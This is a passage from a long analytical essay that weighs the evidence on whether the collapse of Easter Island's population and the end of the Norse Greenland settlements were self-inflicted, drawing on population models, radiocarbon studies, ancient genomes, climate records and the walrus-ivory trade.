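The four paths in the 2018 paper are kinds of curve that the equations can produce. Three of them involve massive loss of life, but that does not make 75 per cent the base rate for disaster, because nobody has observed an alien civilisation to see which path it follows. *Triggering a Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"* (2021), a later paper from the group, doesn't give a base rate either. In its model, the climate cuts growth short over a significant part of the starting conditions tried, but the size of that part depends on which planets and technologies the modellers included.

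### One set of equations, several histories

Brander and Taylor's Easter Island model fits some of the evidence they had. It gives a population of about 3,800 in 1722 and 3,400 in 1774, while contemporary estimates were 3,000 and 2,000. The match is less impressive because they chose the parameters to fit what they already believed about the island, including a peak population of around 10,000. Other estimates of the peak ranged from 7,000 to 20,000.

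The model also does not reproduce the best-known part of the story, the complete loss of the palm forest. Brander and Taylor say the forest was gone by about 1400, but in the simulation more than a third of the stock survives at its lowest point, and the stock then recovers. They can reply that the stock, S, includes the soil, which did not vanish. Later versions allow for worse outcomes. In *Environmental crises past present and future*, Taylor added a tipping point beyond which both the resource and the people die out, and a government that can keep the island from reaching that point by limiting harvests.

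The starting date matters just as much. Brander and Taylor assume the settlers arrived in about 400 CE, but Merico notes that more recent studies favour a date near 1200. At the fastest growth the published values allow, 9.2 per cent a decade, forty people who landed in 1200 would have had fewer than 5,000 descendants by 1722, when the first Europeans arrived. That is about the number the island could support, so the model would show no crash by then. It could still produce one if the modeller made births respond more strongly to food.

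In 2015, Brandt and Merico deliberately tried this sort of adjustment on a model of the island with people, palms, seed-eating rats and, after 1722, European diseases. By changing seven parameters within fairly small ranges, they could produce a collapse before contact, a long, slow decline, or a stable society that fell only when the diseases came. They could not rule out any of the three, though the slow decline best fitted the dates of charcoal from the island.

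The equations show that a society can overshoot without anyone choosing to, but not that the Rapanui did. A forecaster who counts the model as a second piece of evidence alongside the traditional story is counting the story twice. *Chaos in Easter Island Ecology*, a PBS Wisconsin talk, presents such models "not as a treatise on what happened on Easter Island". Merico writes that if the settlers did arrive late and their numbers held steady at around 4,000, every model built on an abrupt collapse will turn out to be "spectacularly ill-posed".

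## Did the people of Easter Island bring about their own collapse?

The basic question behind Merico's doubts about the models is whether the island's population crashed before Europeans arrived. Since 2020, four research teams have studied this question using radiocarbon dates, satellite images and DNA. One found declines, and the other three found no crash.

### The thesis in parts

The *ecocide thesis* is the claim that a society destroyed itself by ruining its environment. *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues, 2024) tests a version of this claim about Easter Island. In this version, Polynesians had arrived by about 1250 CE, and their population grew to about 15,000 as they used up the forest and much of the wildlife. Famine and war escalated to cannibalism, and in the 1600s the population collapsed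 and statue carving abruptly ended. European visitors in the 1700s estimated that 1,500 to 3,000 people lived there, 10 to 20 per cent of the supposed peak.

The Europeans had at least seen the people they were counting, but the figure of 15,000 doesn't come from any recorded count. DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues (2021) write in *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* that much of the case for a crash rests on an assumed mismatch between the island's poor land, its many monuments and its small population when the first ships came. Anyone who thinks that a few thousand people could not have made the statues has to suppose that there were once many more.

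The thesis combines several claims, which need separate evidence:

1. The forest disappeared after people settled the island.
2. People destroyed it.
3. The population grew to about 15,000 and crashed in the 1600s.
4. Famine and war accompanied the crash.
5. Statue making came to a sudden end at the same time.
6. The loss of the forest caused the crash.

A bare island in 1722 is good evidence for the first claim, and people often treat it as if it established the other five.

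### People, rats and 15 million palms

Hardly anyone disputes that the forest vanished. Archaeology Magazine's *Invasive Rats May Have Contributed to Deforestation of Rapa Nui* (2025) gives an estimate of 15 million palms before settlement, but Europeans in 1722 saw only grass, shrubs and a few isolated trees. The dispute is over how much of the forest the islanders destroyed themselves.

Terry Hunt of the University of Arizona and Carl Lipo of Binghamton University are the best-known of the revisionist scholars who dispute the ecocide thesis about Rapa Nui. They think that the Polynesian rat, which arrived with the settlers, did much of the damage. By eating palm nuts, the rats could keep the forest from replacing trees that died of age or that people felled, without harming any grown trees. *Reassessing the Role of Polynesian Rats (Rattus exulans) in Rapa Nui* (Hunt and Lipo, 2025) reports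 a model in which rats that eat 95 per cent of the seeds stop the palms from regenerating. One pair of rats could have grown into more than 11 million in under fifty years, doubling roughly every two years until there was one rat for every 15 square metres of the island.

The model shows only that rats could have done this. Hunt and Lipo now attribute the loss to rats and human clearing together, and Lipo's university, Binghamton University, says only that rats "may" have played the greater role.

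In *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*, Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2020) blame people more directly. They compared the share of palm pollen in the mud of one lake, Rano Raraku, with estimates of climate and human population, and found that population best explained the decline of the palms. They conclude that islanders cleared the forest mainly for farmland. But their equation has no term for rats, which multiplied alongside people after the first canoes landed, so any damage the rats did is attributed to people.

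The settlers brought the rats, so the loss of the forest followed from human activity whether people or rats did more of the damage. The dispute therefore matters less for whether the hazard was self-created than for how much control the islanders had. They could have agreed to stop if they were felling too many trees, but they would have had a hard time protecting nuts from millions of rats. If Hunt and Lipo are right, the islanders may never have decided to cut down all the trees, the decision that Diamond's students asked about.

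Researchers disagree about how badly people needed the forest. Hunt and Lipo (2013) call its loss a tragedy for biodiversity but a success for farming. Burning palms fertilised the poor soil for a while, and islanders then covered their plots with stones that kept the ground moist and released minerals. DiNapoli and colleagues add that there is no evidence palms were an important food. Lima and colleagues object that clearing the forest caused widespread erosion between about 1200 and 1650 and deprived the islanders of fresh water and nutrients. They agree, however, that the stone gardens helped limit erosion.

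The islanders evidently kept eating a lot of seafood, even if they caught it close to shore. This is evidence against another part of the popular story, that they starved because they had no wood for fishing canoes. A team that included Lipo tested human bones from two sites, dating from about 1400 to the period after contact. According to Binghamton University, around half the protein in these people's diet came from the sea.

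### Fifteen genomes

Moreno-Mayar and colleagues looked for the population crash in the DNA of people born after its supposed date. They sequenced the genomes of fifteen Rapanui whose remains are in a Paris museum. Collectors took the remains of eleven by 1877 and of the other four in 1934–35. The radiocarbon dates span a broad range, from 1670 to 1950, but the team thinks it unlikely that any of the fifteen was born after the 1860s, when slave raids and disease nearly emptied the island. None were close relatives, and each genome combines DNA from many ancestors who were alive in the 1600s, so the sample is more informative than its size suggests.

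A population crash leaves a mark on the DNA of later generations. Genetic variants that sit near each other on a chromosome tend to pass to children together, and reshuffling gradually separates them. In a small population, chance makes some combinations of variants common, so the links between variants are stronger than in a large population. Links between distant variants on a chromosome reflect recent generations, because reshuffling breaks them up fastest, and links between close variants reflect earlier ones. The team used a program called HapNe-LD to turn this pattern into a curve of *effective population size* over the last hundred generations. Effective size is not a headcount but the size of an idealised population that would show the same genetic pattern, and the team used only the shape of the curve.

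The curve is lowest about 28 generations before the fifteen people were born and then rises steadily, with no dip in the 1600s. However, different histories can produce nearly the same curve, so the team simulated populations that shrank twice, once when settlers founded the colony and again in a later crash. They varied the date and severity of both events and the rate of growth between them. For each simulated history, they generated artificial genomes, ran the same program on them, and compared the resulting curve with the real one.

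Histories with no second crash matched best. Those in which a second crash left only 10 to 50 per cent of the population fitted badly. Another check used *runs of homozygosity*, which are stretches where a person has inherited the same DNA from both parents. They are common in people whose ancestors came from a small group. This check ruled out only crashes that left 20 per cent of the population or less.

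Both methods reject the crash that the ecocide thesis describes, a fall from 15,000 to 3,000 people, which leaves 20 per cent of the population. Only the first method rejects a fall from 6,000 to 3,000, which leaves half. Neither rejects a fall from 4,500 to 3,000. Losing a third of the population would count as a catastrophe in most countries today, so "no collapse" has a narrower meaning here than the phrase suggests.

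The curve is also coarse. Its low point is 28 generations before about 1800. At 29 years per generation, that is roughly 990 CE, more than two centuries before the likely date of settlement. Either the low point belongs to an earlier stage of the Polynesians' migration or the method's dates are imprecise. The growth rate is also odd. The genomes fit badly with growth of more than 0.3 per cent a year, but at that rate a population would only quadruple between 1250 and 1722. The colony would have needed more than 700 founders to reach 3,000 by then, unless effective size grew more slowly than the actual number of people. The team warns that effective sizes are hard to translate into headcounts.

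In the published *Peer Review File*, one referee, an expert on the region but not a geneticist, pointed out that the finding depends on simulations rather than on skeletons or other remains from the 1600s. Another referee thought the study settled a long debate. I think both are right, but about crashes of different sizes. The simulations are convincing against a loss of 80 or 90 per cent of the population, which would have been hard to miss, but much less convincing against a loss of a third.

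### Two readings of the radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists can also estimate population from the charcoal and bones people leave behind. More people leave more of them, so a period with many surviving radiocarbon dates was probably populous. Each date is a spread of possible years, and researchers add the spreads together into a curve called a *summed probability distribution*.

Lima and colleagues, who built such a curve from 244 dates, offer the best recent defence of a collapse before contact. Their curve climbs quickly from about 1150, then falls between 1430 and 1550 and again between 1640 and 1700. They then fitted equations in which the population grows towards the island's carrying capacity. These explained 61 per cent of the variation in the curve when the carrying capacity was constant, and about 90 per cent when it changed with palm cover or climate.

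For climate they used the Southern Oscillation Index, a measure of air pressure across the Pacific whose positive values go with dry years on the island. The index correlates only weakly with the island's rainfall in modern records (−0.34), accounting for about 12 per cent of the variation from year to year. The equations' high scores are also less impressive than they look, because the team first smoothed the curve over a hundred years and then took one reading every thirty. That leaves about 22 readings, and neighbouring ones share much of the same data.

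Even if these declines were real, they would not support the ecocide thesis. The first begins almost two centuries before the crash in the usual story. Lima and colleagues, the main defenders of a collapse, also think that a drying climate caused the declines by reducing the harvest per person. They describe deforestation, which the usual story blames for the crash, as a result of the demand for farmland and "not a cause in itself of population collapse".

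DiNapoli and colleagues doubt that the declines happened. Laboratories use a calibration curve to convert radiocarbon years into calendar years, because the amount of radioactive carbon in the air has varied over time. Where the curve is steep, as it is between about 1375 and 1500, a common way of scaling the dates creates an artificial spike, so a steadily growing population would seem to shoot up and fall back at about the time of the first decline. They also found that the earlier team had split a single settlement, Anakena, into about fifteen sites and included some seventy dates from ceremonial places, which may reflect religious building rather than the number of people.

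Their own study used 201 dates from 47 places where people had lived or produced food. They compared four versions of an equation for population growth towards a limit: one with a fixed limit, one in which palm cover could change the limit, one in which climate could, and one in which both could. For each version they sampled 250,000 combinations of settings, simulated the set of radiocarbon dates each would leave, and kept the 1,000 that came closest to the real set. Calibration distorts the simulated dates as well as the real ones, so the method allows for those distortions. In all four versions the population grew steadily until Europeans arrived.

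The four versions of the model fitted about equally well, and DiNapoli and colleagues admit that they may have too few dates to tell them apart. The estimated effects of palm cover and climate centre on zero but could be positive or negative. In all four versions, the population falls only when forest loss or drought lowers the number of people the island can support, and none includes the overshoot and crash that Brander and Taylor imagined. The study therefore shows that steady growth is enough to explain the dates. That is a good reason to reject the earlier claim of two collapses, but DiNapoli and colleagues go too far when they say that their results "falsify" a decline before contact.

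Other dates support this more modest reading. DiNapoli and colleagues cite an earlier study by Mulrooney, who found that dates from settlements did not fit a collapse in about 1680. They also cite a study of 428 pieces of obsidian, a volcanic glass that slowly absorbs water once broken, so the depth of the damp layer shows roughly when it was broken. The researchers concluded that the evidence was against an island-wide collapse. Lima and colleagues cite the same obsidian study to support their own view, because farming did decline in some places from about 1660. These readings are compatible if people abandoned some districts but stayed in others.

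### Rock gardens and a tenfold error

Another way to test the figure of 15,000 is to ask whether the island could have fed that many people. One earlier study of soils and rainfall estimated a maximum population of about 3,500 to 17,500, depending mainly on how much nitrogen the crops could get. Lipo, DiNapoli and Hunt (2018) criticized the study in *Rain, Sun, Soil, and Sweat*, and Puleston, Ladefoged and colleagues (2018) replied for the original team in *Response*. Even if the island could have fed 17,500 people, it may never have had more than a few thousand, so a high maximum is not evidence of a crash. A low maximum would be much more informative, because it would rule out a population of 15,000.

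*Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis* (Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the island could support only a small population. The team mapped the island's rock gardens, the stone-covered plots where farmers grew sweet potatoes. They recorded gardens and other kinds of ground in field surveys, then trained a computer program to recognise the gardens in satellite images taken in shortwave infrared light, which is sensitive to moisture and minerals. The program classified about 82 per cent of its test samples correctly, compared with about 60 per cent in the previous survey, which had misclassified roads and lava flows as gardens.

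The team reports 0.76 square kilometres of gardens, about a fifth of the lowest earlier estimate, and calculates that they could have fed between 716 and 3,901 people, with an average of about 2,000. Adding half as much again for seafood and other crops gives about 3,000, which matches what the first Europeans reported.

There seems to be a mistake in this calculation. A square kilometre is 100 hectares, so 0.76 square kilometres is 76 hectares, but the table of populations uses 760. The formula is simple enough to check:

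people fed = hectares × tonnes of sweet potato per hectare a year × 2,809 ÷ 2,785

Here 2,809 is the number of calories a day that one tonne a year provides, and 2,785 is the number that one person needs. With 760 hectares and a yield of 5.09 tonnes, the answer is the published maximum of 3,901. With 76 hectares, it is 390. Correcting the area changes every row of the table in the same way:

| How often farmers used the land | Soil nitrogen | People fed by 760 hectares, as published | People fed by 76 hectares |
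|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | Low | 1,119 | 112 |
| Every year | High | 3,901 | 390 |
| Five years on, five off | Low | 912 | 91 |
| Five years on, five off | High | 3,066 | 307 |
| Three years on, fifteen off | Low | 716 | 72 |
| Three years on, fifteen off | High | 2,248 | 225 |

The table looks wrong, rather than the area. Archaeology Magazine's *How Many People Lived on Rapa Nui?* gives the area of the gardens as 185 acres, or about 75 hectares. Bower (2024), in *A new study challenges the idea*, says they cover less than half of one per cent of the island, which is right for 76 hectares but far too low for 760. Both articles also repeat the figure of about 3,900 people. No correction has been found.

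The paper can't keep both of its main results. With the smaller area, the average population falls to about 200 people, or 300 with the allowance for other food, yet Europeans saw at least 1,500. If the gardens could feed only a small part of the people who certainly lived there, most of the food came from other sources, and we can't infer from the area of the gardens how large the population might have been. If 760 hectares were correct, the population figures would stand, but the gardens would cover 7.6 square kilometres, more than the lowest earlier estimate of 4.9. The claim that previous surveys had greatly exaggerated the gardens would then lose much of its force.

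The comparison with the earlier maximum of about 16,000 people has another weakness. For that row of the table, the team uses 3,134 hectares, or 19 per cent of the island. Bower says an earlier study found that share suitable for sweet potatoes. If so, the table compares land that farmers could have used with gardens still visible today.

Critics had other objections. Christopher Stevenson, a co-author of two earlier studies, told Bower that the program was trained on gardens near the coast and missed known ones on the slopes of the largest volcano. Sarah Sherwood and Jo Anne Van Tilburg found signs of crops in very fertile soil at an inland site where people carved statues, and those crops needed no rock garden. They also note that nobody knows which gardens were in use at the same time, so the gardens might even be a failed attempt to feed a fast-growing population. Davis and colleagues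 acknowledge that modern building and ploughing have disturbed about 25 square kilometres, though they think few gardens stood there. Davis defends the estimate as a guide for further work, but it hardly seems useful even for that once the area is corrected.

### Drought, statues and war

In a 2025 study, Balascio, Bradley and colleagues reconstructed the island's rainfall from ancient leaf wax. Plants build the wax with hydrogen from rainwater, so its chemistry preserves a trace of past rain. Two separate records from wetland mud show a lasting drought from the mid-sixteenth century. *What Really Happened on Easter Island?*, Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's interview with team members, puts the drop at roughly 600 to 800 millimetres of rain a year compared with the previous three centuries.

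A drought that began in about 1550 can't have caused the first decline that Lima and colleagues found, which started in 1430, although it could have contributed to the second, between 1640 and 1700. If dry weather caused hardship in the 1600s, the islanders did not create that hazard, even if bare ground made its effects worse. And if no large crash followed the loss of so much rain, they coped rather well. DiNapoli and colleagues cite research suggesting that the islanders turned to groundwater along the coast when the crater lakes dried up.

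The drought coincides with a decline in the building of *ahu*, the stone platforms on which the statues stood. Statue making is usually said to have ended in about 1600, but Binghamton University reports that Lipo and others found it continued well past that date. Lima and colleagues read the same team's dates as showing a peak in about 1450 and a slowdown from 1550. Building could have slowed without stopping, which would also fit the drought. The timing suggests a link, but islanders might also have built less because a new cult, centred on a birdman, was by then replacing their old religion.

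Moving the statues may not have required cutting down many trees either. The Debrief reported in October 2025 that experiments and computer simulations supported the theory that teams "walked" the statues upright to their platforms, rather than rolling them on felled palms as in the popular account. That would remove one reason for cutting down trees, though farmers still had reason to clear them.

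None of this evidence tests the claim about war. Genomes and radiocarbon dates can reveal a large loss of life but not injuries, and none of the methods described here would detect a war that killed a tenth of the islanders. Evidence of war would have to come from injured skeletons, fortifications or weapons. However, the studies do remove one of the main reasons for supposing that a great war took place, since there is no longer a loss of 12,000 people to explain.

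### The collapse that outsiders caused

Rapa Nui did lose almost its entire population, but in the nineteenth century. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues recount that slave raiders from Peru kidnapped a third of the islanders in the 1860s. International protests secured the return of only a few. Smallpox then broke out, and the population fell to an estimated 110. If it started at 3,000, it fell by 96 per cent, a greater loss than the ecocide thesis proposes.

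This was a collapse by Diamond's definition, and there is no serious doubt that it happened. But raiders and a disease from overseas caused it, so, like the collapse of Carthage, it was not self-created. It has probably also influenced how people see the island's earlier history. Visitors after the 1860s found a tiny community among hundreds of enormous statues, and could easily have concluded that some ancient disaster explained the contrast.

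The island may have suffered smaller losses before then. European visitors killed some islanders and brought infections the others had no resistance to. Lima and colleagues mention a possible decline, of unknown cause, between 1722 and 1774. Population estimates from 1774 or later may therefore include the effects of contact, so they are a poor guide to how many people lived on the island before Europeans arrived.

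### How each part of the thesis stands

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The forest disappeared after settlement | True |
| People destroyed it | Largely true, with help from rats they had brought; the shares are unsettled |
| A population of about 15,000 crashed in the 1600s | Very probably false; a fall of less than half remains possible |
| Famine and war accompanied the crash | Untested by these studies, and no longer needed to explain a huge loss of life |
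| Statue making suddenly ended | Probably false; it seems to have slowed from the mid-1500s |
| The loss of the forest caused a crash | Unsupported, since there was probably no such crash to cause |

The case against a crash depends mostly on the genomes. The studies that reject a crash are not fully independent of one another, because DiNapoli, Lipo and Hunt co-wrote both the radiocarbon study and the rock-garden study, and Hunt and Lipo also wrote the work on rats. None of the three took part in the genetic study. Even if we set aside the garden calculation and give the radiocarbon dates only modest weight, we still have good reason to reject a population loss of 80 or 90 per cent.

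A forecaster might reasonably put the chance of a crash on that scale at less than one in ten, and the chance of some smaller decline before 1722 considerably higher. Drought would explain the smaller decline at least as well as the loss of the palms. The environmental damage was real, and the palm species is extinct. But present evidence suggests that the islanders survived the damage and were still farming, fishing and raising monuments when the Dutch arrived.

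## Did the Norse in Greenland fail through their own choices?

Archaeologists dispute whether Rapa Nui's population crashed before 1722, but they agree that the Norse settlements in Greenland ended. Farmers from Iceland arrived in about 985 and settled two stretches of the southwest coast. The Eastern Settlement was the larger, and the Western Settlement lay about 385 kilometres to its northwest. Estimates of their combined peak population range from 1,400 to 3,000. The Western Settlement was empty by the end of the fourteenth century. The last written record of the Norse in Greenland dates from 1408, and the Eastern Settlement was empty by about 1450.

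The end of Norse Greenland was a collapse by Diamond's definition, so the dispute is about its cause. Diamond blames the Norse for wearing out the soil, refusing to eat fish or learn from the Inuit, and keeping cattle in an unsuitable climate because cattle brought status. He argues that they could have survived the outside pressures if they had been willing to change.

### Soil, cattle and fish

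The claim about soil has held up least well. In *Disequilibrium, Adaptation, and the Norse Settlement of Greenland*, Jackson, Arneborg and colleagues (2018) agree that farming sped up erosion, but argue that it did so in far fewer places than writers often suggest. Erosion had little effect on the home fields where farmers grew hay for the winter. Norse farmers did much greater damage to the soil of Iceland, where people still farm. The Greenlanders also spread their grazing over distant summer pastures, and many gave up pigs, which tear up grassland.

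Diamond is partly right about cattle, which were a mark of rank. Rich farms went on keeping plenty of them, while many poorer farms switched mostly to goats, which are hardier, and kept only a few cows. But the big herds may have been useful to everybody. *Cultural adaptation, compounding vulnerabilities and conjunctures in Norse Greenland* (Dugmore, McGovern and colleagues, 2012) describes a simulation of how much fodder, milk and meat the farms could produce. A farmer who slaughtered animals to get through a hard winter needed three to five years to rebuild the herd, and several bad winters close together could leave a small farm with too few animals to breed. Large farms on good pasture could survive such winters, and presumably restocked their neighbours. Small farmers tended to become tenants of the large farms in return for this security.

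In the same simulation, no realistic farm could feed its household without wild food. The Norse ate a lot of it, but hardly any fish. Excavators find few fish bones even when they sieve the soil carefully, which Diamond took as a sign of irrational reluctance. Dugmore and colleagues have a simpler explanation. Icelanders fished in winter, when they had little else to do, but sea ice made that difficult in Greenland. Huge numbers of harp and hooded seals swam along the Greenland coast each spring, when the winter stores were running out. The settlers switched from cod to seal almost as soon as they arrived.

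The Norse switched to eating more seafood, even if they refused to change in other ways. Seafood leaves a different balance of carbon and nitrogen isotopes in human bone than food from the land does. Measurements of Norse skeletons by Jette Arneborg and others suggest that the Norse got about 40 per cent of their diet from the sea in the eleventh century and about 80 per cent in the last phase of settlement. Seal bones became more common in their rubbish heaps over the same period.

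Jackson and colleagues criticize the Norse more carefully, for repeatedly adjusting their farming but never giving it up. For example, the Greenlanders widely used manure, which had long improved hay fields in Norway. But manured soil holds more water, and as winters grew colder that water froze, thawed late in spring and shortened the growing season. Farmers who responded to a poor harvest with more manure could have made the next one worse.

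### Why the Norse did not hunt like the Inuit

The evidence supports Diamond better on the Inuit. The Thule Inuit, ancestors of today's Greenland Inuit, reached the outer fjords of the Norse settlements by the fourteenth century. In winter they hunted ringed seals at breathing holes in the ice. Bones of these seals are common at Inuit sites and rare at Norse ones, and excavators have found no sign that the Norse adopted Inuit harpoons or sealskin clothing. Ringed seals could have given the Norse fresh meat in winter without taking anyone away from the hay harvest or the spring hunt.

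But calling this a refusal assumes the Norse could have learned to do it. The equipment was complicated, and Inuit children began practising with miniature harpoons and kayaks. Norse adults would have needed long, friendly contact with Inuit hunters to catch up. Norse objects found at Inuit sites show that there was some contact, but it was not always friendly. Icelandic annals record that in 1379 the *Skrælings*, as the Norse called the Inuit, killed eighteen Greenlanders and enslaved two boys. Dugmore and colleagues estimate that the Norse could have lost as much as 5 per cent of their active hunters in such a raid, which would mean they had only about 360 to begin with.

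Dugmore and colleagues also wonder whether the Christian Norse found the Inuit too alien to copy. They think the solidarity that let scattered farmers hunt seals together may have made it harder for them to learn from people they saw as heathens. This is a guess about what the Norse Greenlanders thought, and none of them left an account of it.

It's also unclear whether more seal meat would have saved them. Orri Vésteinsson, an archaeologist at the University of Iceland who worked on the 2012 paper, says in Live Science's *Drought helped push the Vikings out of Greenland, new study finds* that there is no evidence the Norse were short of food and that "they still had plenty of food in the pantry". If he is right, the Norse missed an opportunity by not hunting ringed seals, but this didn't cause the colony's end.

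### How a good response became a danger

Dugmore and colleagues give nearly the opposite account from Diamond's. In the late thirteenth and early fourteenth centuries, the Norse faced a series of problems they had no experience of. A huge volcanic eruption in 1257 disturbed the climate worldwide. The climate generally cooled, but it also swung between warm and cold extremes more violently than in previous generations, and summer sea ice increased. Farms produced less hay and so less milk and meat.

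The Greenlanders had few other sources of food. Hunting more caribou or harbour seals, which stay near one coast, would soon have wiped out the local populations. The migrating seals were effectively unlimited, so people in the Eastern Settlement put more boats and crews into the spring hunt. This worked, and their settlement outlasted the Western Settlement by decades.

Relying on the seal hunt also concentrated their risks. When households lived on a mixture of milk, caribou and seal, a bad year for one food could be an ordinary year for the others. The hunt probably needed most of the community's boats and able-bodied men at the same time. They killed the seals offshore and had to bring tonnes of meat through drifting ice to farms far up the fjords. The more of their food came from this hunt, the more they could lose in a single storm or raid, and storms grew worse, especially after 1425.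 Dugmore and colleagues call this dependence a *rigidity trap*, in which people refine a successful method until they can no longer manage without it.

The first half of this argument, that the Norse grew more dependent on seals, is well supported because the skeletons and the rubbish heaps are separate evidence for it. The second half is more speculative. Dugmore and colleagues show that a boating disaster would have been ruinous, but they cite none that ended the colony. They also don't claim that the hunt alone ended it, and they give as much weight to the loss of trade.

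*Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* uses a mathematical model to suggest another way that success could have made the Norse vulnerable. In the model, groups that divide skilled work among specialists can support a more complex culture but lose skills more easily when their numbers are small. The paper offers Greenland as a possible example. A few thousand people might have been enough to sustain a specialised society while ships brought newcomers and knowledge from other Norse communities, but too few once the ships stopped. The Inuit had less division of labour, so a small band could retain more of the knowledge it needed.

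### Drying, cooling and rising water

Researchers have also looked for pressures that the Norse could not have controlled. Many earlier climate records came from ice cores drilled far from the farms, so Boyang Zhao, Raymond Bradley and others took mud from the bed of a lake near the Eastern Settlement. Their 2022 study estimated past temperatures from a type of fat preserved in the mud, and rainfall from leaf wax, the same kind of evidence that revealed the drought on Rapa Nui. Eos' *Evidence of drought provides clues to a Viking mystery* reports that the researchers expected a sharp fall in temperature at the end of the settlement but did not find one. The area was fairly wet just before the settlers came, became drier over the centuries, and was driest in the century after they were gone.

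Drought matters in Greenland because animals depend on stored hay for much of the year. TheScienceBreaker's *Drought may have prompted the Vikings departure from Greenland* notes that a drought in 2008 halved hay production in the south. The Norse could not import hay, as farmers can today, and ditches at several farms show that they irrigated their fields instead.

Zhao says that drought was never the only reason. Vésteinsson points out that the study doesn't show how much less grass would have grown. A drying trend that lasted five centuries also can't explain by itself why the settlement ended in about 1450 rather than a hundred years earlier. Kevin Smith, an archaeologist at Brown University, told Live Science that many other records from Greenland suggest cooling. One comes from lakes near the Western Settlement, where temperatures fell by several degrees within decades, according to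 a press release quoted in Discover's *The rise and fall of societies in Greenland*. Both findings could be right, since the two settlements were far apart, and Zhao accepts that the western one cooled.

The sea was also rising, even though the ice sheet was growing. Marisa Borreggine and others explain in *Sea-level rise in Southwest Greenland as a contributor to Viking abandonment* (2023) that the ice pressed down the land beneath and around it, while its mass pulled the nearby ocean towards the coast. They used landforms and lake cores to estimate how much ice had formed, then put these estimates into a sea-level model with a resolution of about one kilometre. In the model, the water rose by as much as 3.3 metres during the Norse period, or about 7 millimetres a year on average, and flooded 204 square kilometres.

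Some Norse buildings certainly ended up in the water, including a warehouse at Igaliku. Columbia Climate School's *Vikings Abandoned Greenland Centuries Ago in Face of Rising Seas* (2023) reports that 75 per cent of known Norse sites are within a kilometre of a flooded area, but this is weaker evidence of widespread flooding than it seems. The Norse farmed along fjords, so most farms would be near the water in any case, and a farm 900 metres from the flooding might have lost nothing.

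All three explanations also draw on the change in diet as evidence. Jackson and colleagues link it to cooling, Zhao's team to drought, and the Columbia article to fields lost to salt water. Anything that made farming harder would have pushed people towards seals, so we can't tell from the skeletons which explanation is right. The question of blame doesn't depend on the answer, because the Norse did not cause the cold, the drought or the rising sea.

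### The walrus trade

The Norse in Greenland may have helped cause the decline of their own walrus hunting. They sold Europe walrus tusks, which were prized for carving, and bought iron and other goods they could not produce. In 1327 they paid a Church tax for a crusade mostly in ivory, and the payment was worth more than the annual tax from about 4,000 Icelandic farms.

*Greenland Norse walrus exploitation deep into the Arctic* (Ruiz-Puerta, Jarrett and colleagues, 2024) traced where the ivory came from. Walruses in different waters have distinct DNA, so the team compared 31 walrus pieces from medieval trading and settlement sites with 100 samples of known origin. Most of the eleven pieces from before about 1120 came from animals around Iceland or near the Greenland settlements. Fourteen of the twenty later pieces came from the North Water, an area of open sea between northern Greenland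 and Canada.

A large sailing ship needed about thirty days to reach the North Water from the Western Settlement and fifteen to get back, in a summer season of around ten weeks. A crew that returned late missed the hay harvest. Ruiz-Puerta and colleagues suggest that the Norse went so far because they had used up the nearer walrus herds, as they had earlier in Iceland, where the walrus died out.

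If the Norse hunted farther north because they had depleted the nearest walrus herd, this was a classic self-created hazard. But 31 pieces is a small sample, and at least two of the later ones still came from that herd. European demand was also rising, which could have drawn hunters north even if walruses remained closer to home. Some of the northern ivory may have come from trade with the Inuit or with the Tuniit, an earlier Arctic people.

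The fall in demand is easier to document, and the Greenlanders did not cause it. Russian traders began to compete with them in the thirteenth century, and by 1400 Europe could get walrus products from the Barents Sea. The Black Death struck Norway in the 1340s, and after the Scandinavian crowns united in 1397 the government took little interest in Greenland. German merchants of the Hanseatic League took over the North Atlantic trade, but they wanted dried fish for growing cities. Greenland had none to sell, and it also lacked timber for large ships. Regular voyages from Norway stopped after the 1370s, and the last known voyage took place in about 1420.

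Dugmore, Keller and McGovern (2007), in *Norse Greenland Settlement*, thought economic changes might have been "crucial if not dominant" in the colony's fate. This is plausible but hard to prove with evidence from Greenland itself. *Ancient DNA reveals the chronology of walrus ivory trade from Norse Greenland* warns that DNA can't explain why trading patterns changed and reveals less about the colony's end than about its rise.

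### Did they die or leave?

The popular picture of the last Norse Greenlanders starving in their farmhouses could be roughly right for the Western Settlement. Ívar Bárðarson, a Norwegian priest sent to Greenland in 1341, wrote that the Skrælings had destroyed it, but Dugmore and colleagues think the most likely immediate cause of its collapse was a late-winter food shortage in a place with at most 600 to 800 people and little outside help. Some survivors may have moved to the Eastern Settlement, which would fit one estimate that the population there did not peak until about 1380.

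The Eastern Settlement could have emptied much more gently, through emigration. An epidemic, probably plague, killed up to half of Iceland's people between 1402 and 1404. Smith suggests that the vacant farms may have tempted Greenlanders, who would have found better conditions there for the farming they knew. If 2,000 people lived in the Eastern Settlement in 1380 and it was empty by 1450, it lost a net average of about 29 people a year. That is within the range of a single large Norse ship's crew, which was 15 to 40 people.

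The main difficulty with this idea is the shortage of ships. If everyone had to leave by the last known voyage, in about 1420, the average rises to fifty people a year, at a time when regular ship traffic had stopped. But the Greenlanders had some seagoing ships of their own. One reached Iceland in 1347 with seventeen men aboard, after a trip to North America.

Emigration could also have led to disaster. Young people would have been the most likely to leave, and each departure would have left fewer people for a seal hunt that needed nearly everyone. At some point too few would have remained to carry on, even if nobody had starved until then. Steady emigration followed by a hard end for the few who stayed seems more likely than a sudden catastrophe in a settlement of 2,000, but the evidence is thin. It may not improve much, because warm, dry conditions are destroying organic remains in the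 inland areas where the Norse lived, according to *Assessing the consequences of recent climate change on World Heritage sites*.

The difference matters to a forecaster. The Eastern Settlement collapsed either way, but its end was not a disaster for most of its people if they moved to better farms in Iceland.

### Adapted, then failed

The older reading still appears in recent work. *Hiding in plain sight*, a 2025 study that identified sealskin in the bindings of medieval manuscripts, repeats in passing that Norse hunting techniques could not adapt to the cold. The skeletal evidence contradicts this as a general claim, although the Norse did lack one technique, winter hunting on the ice.

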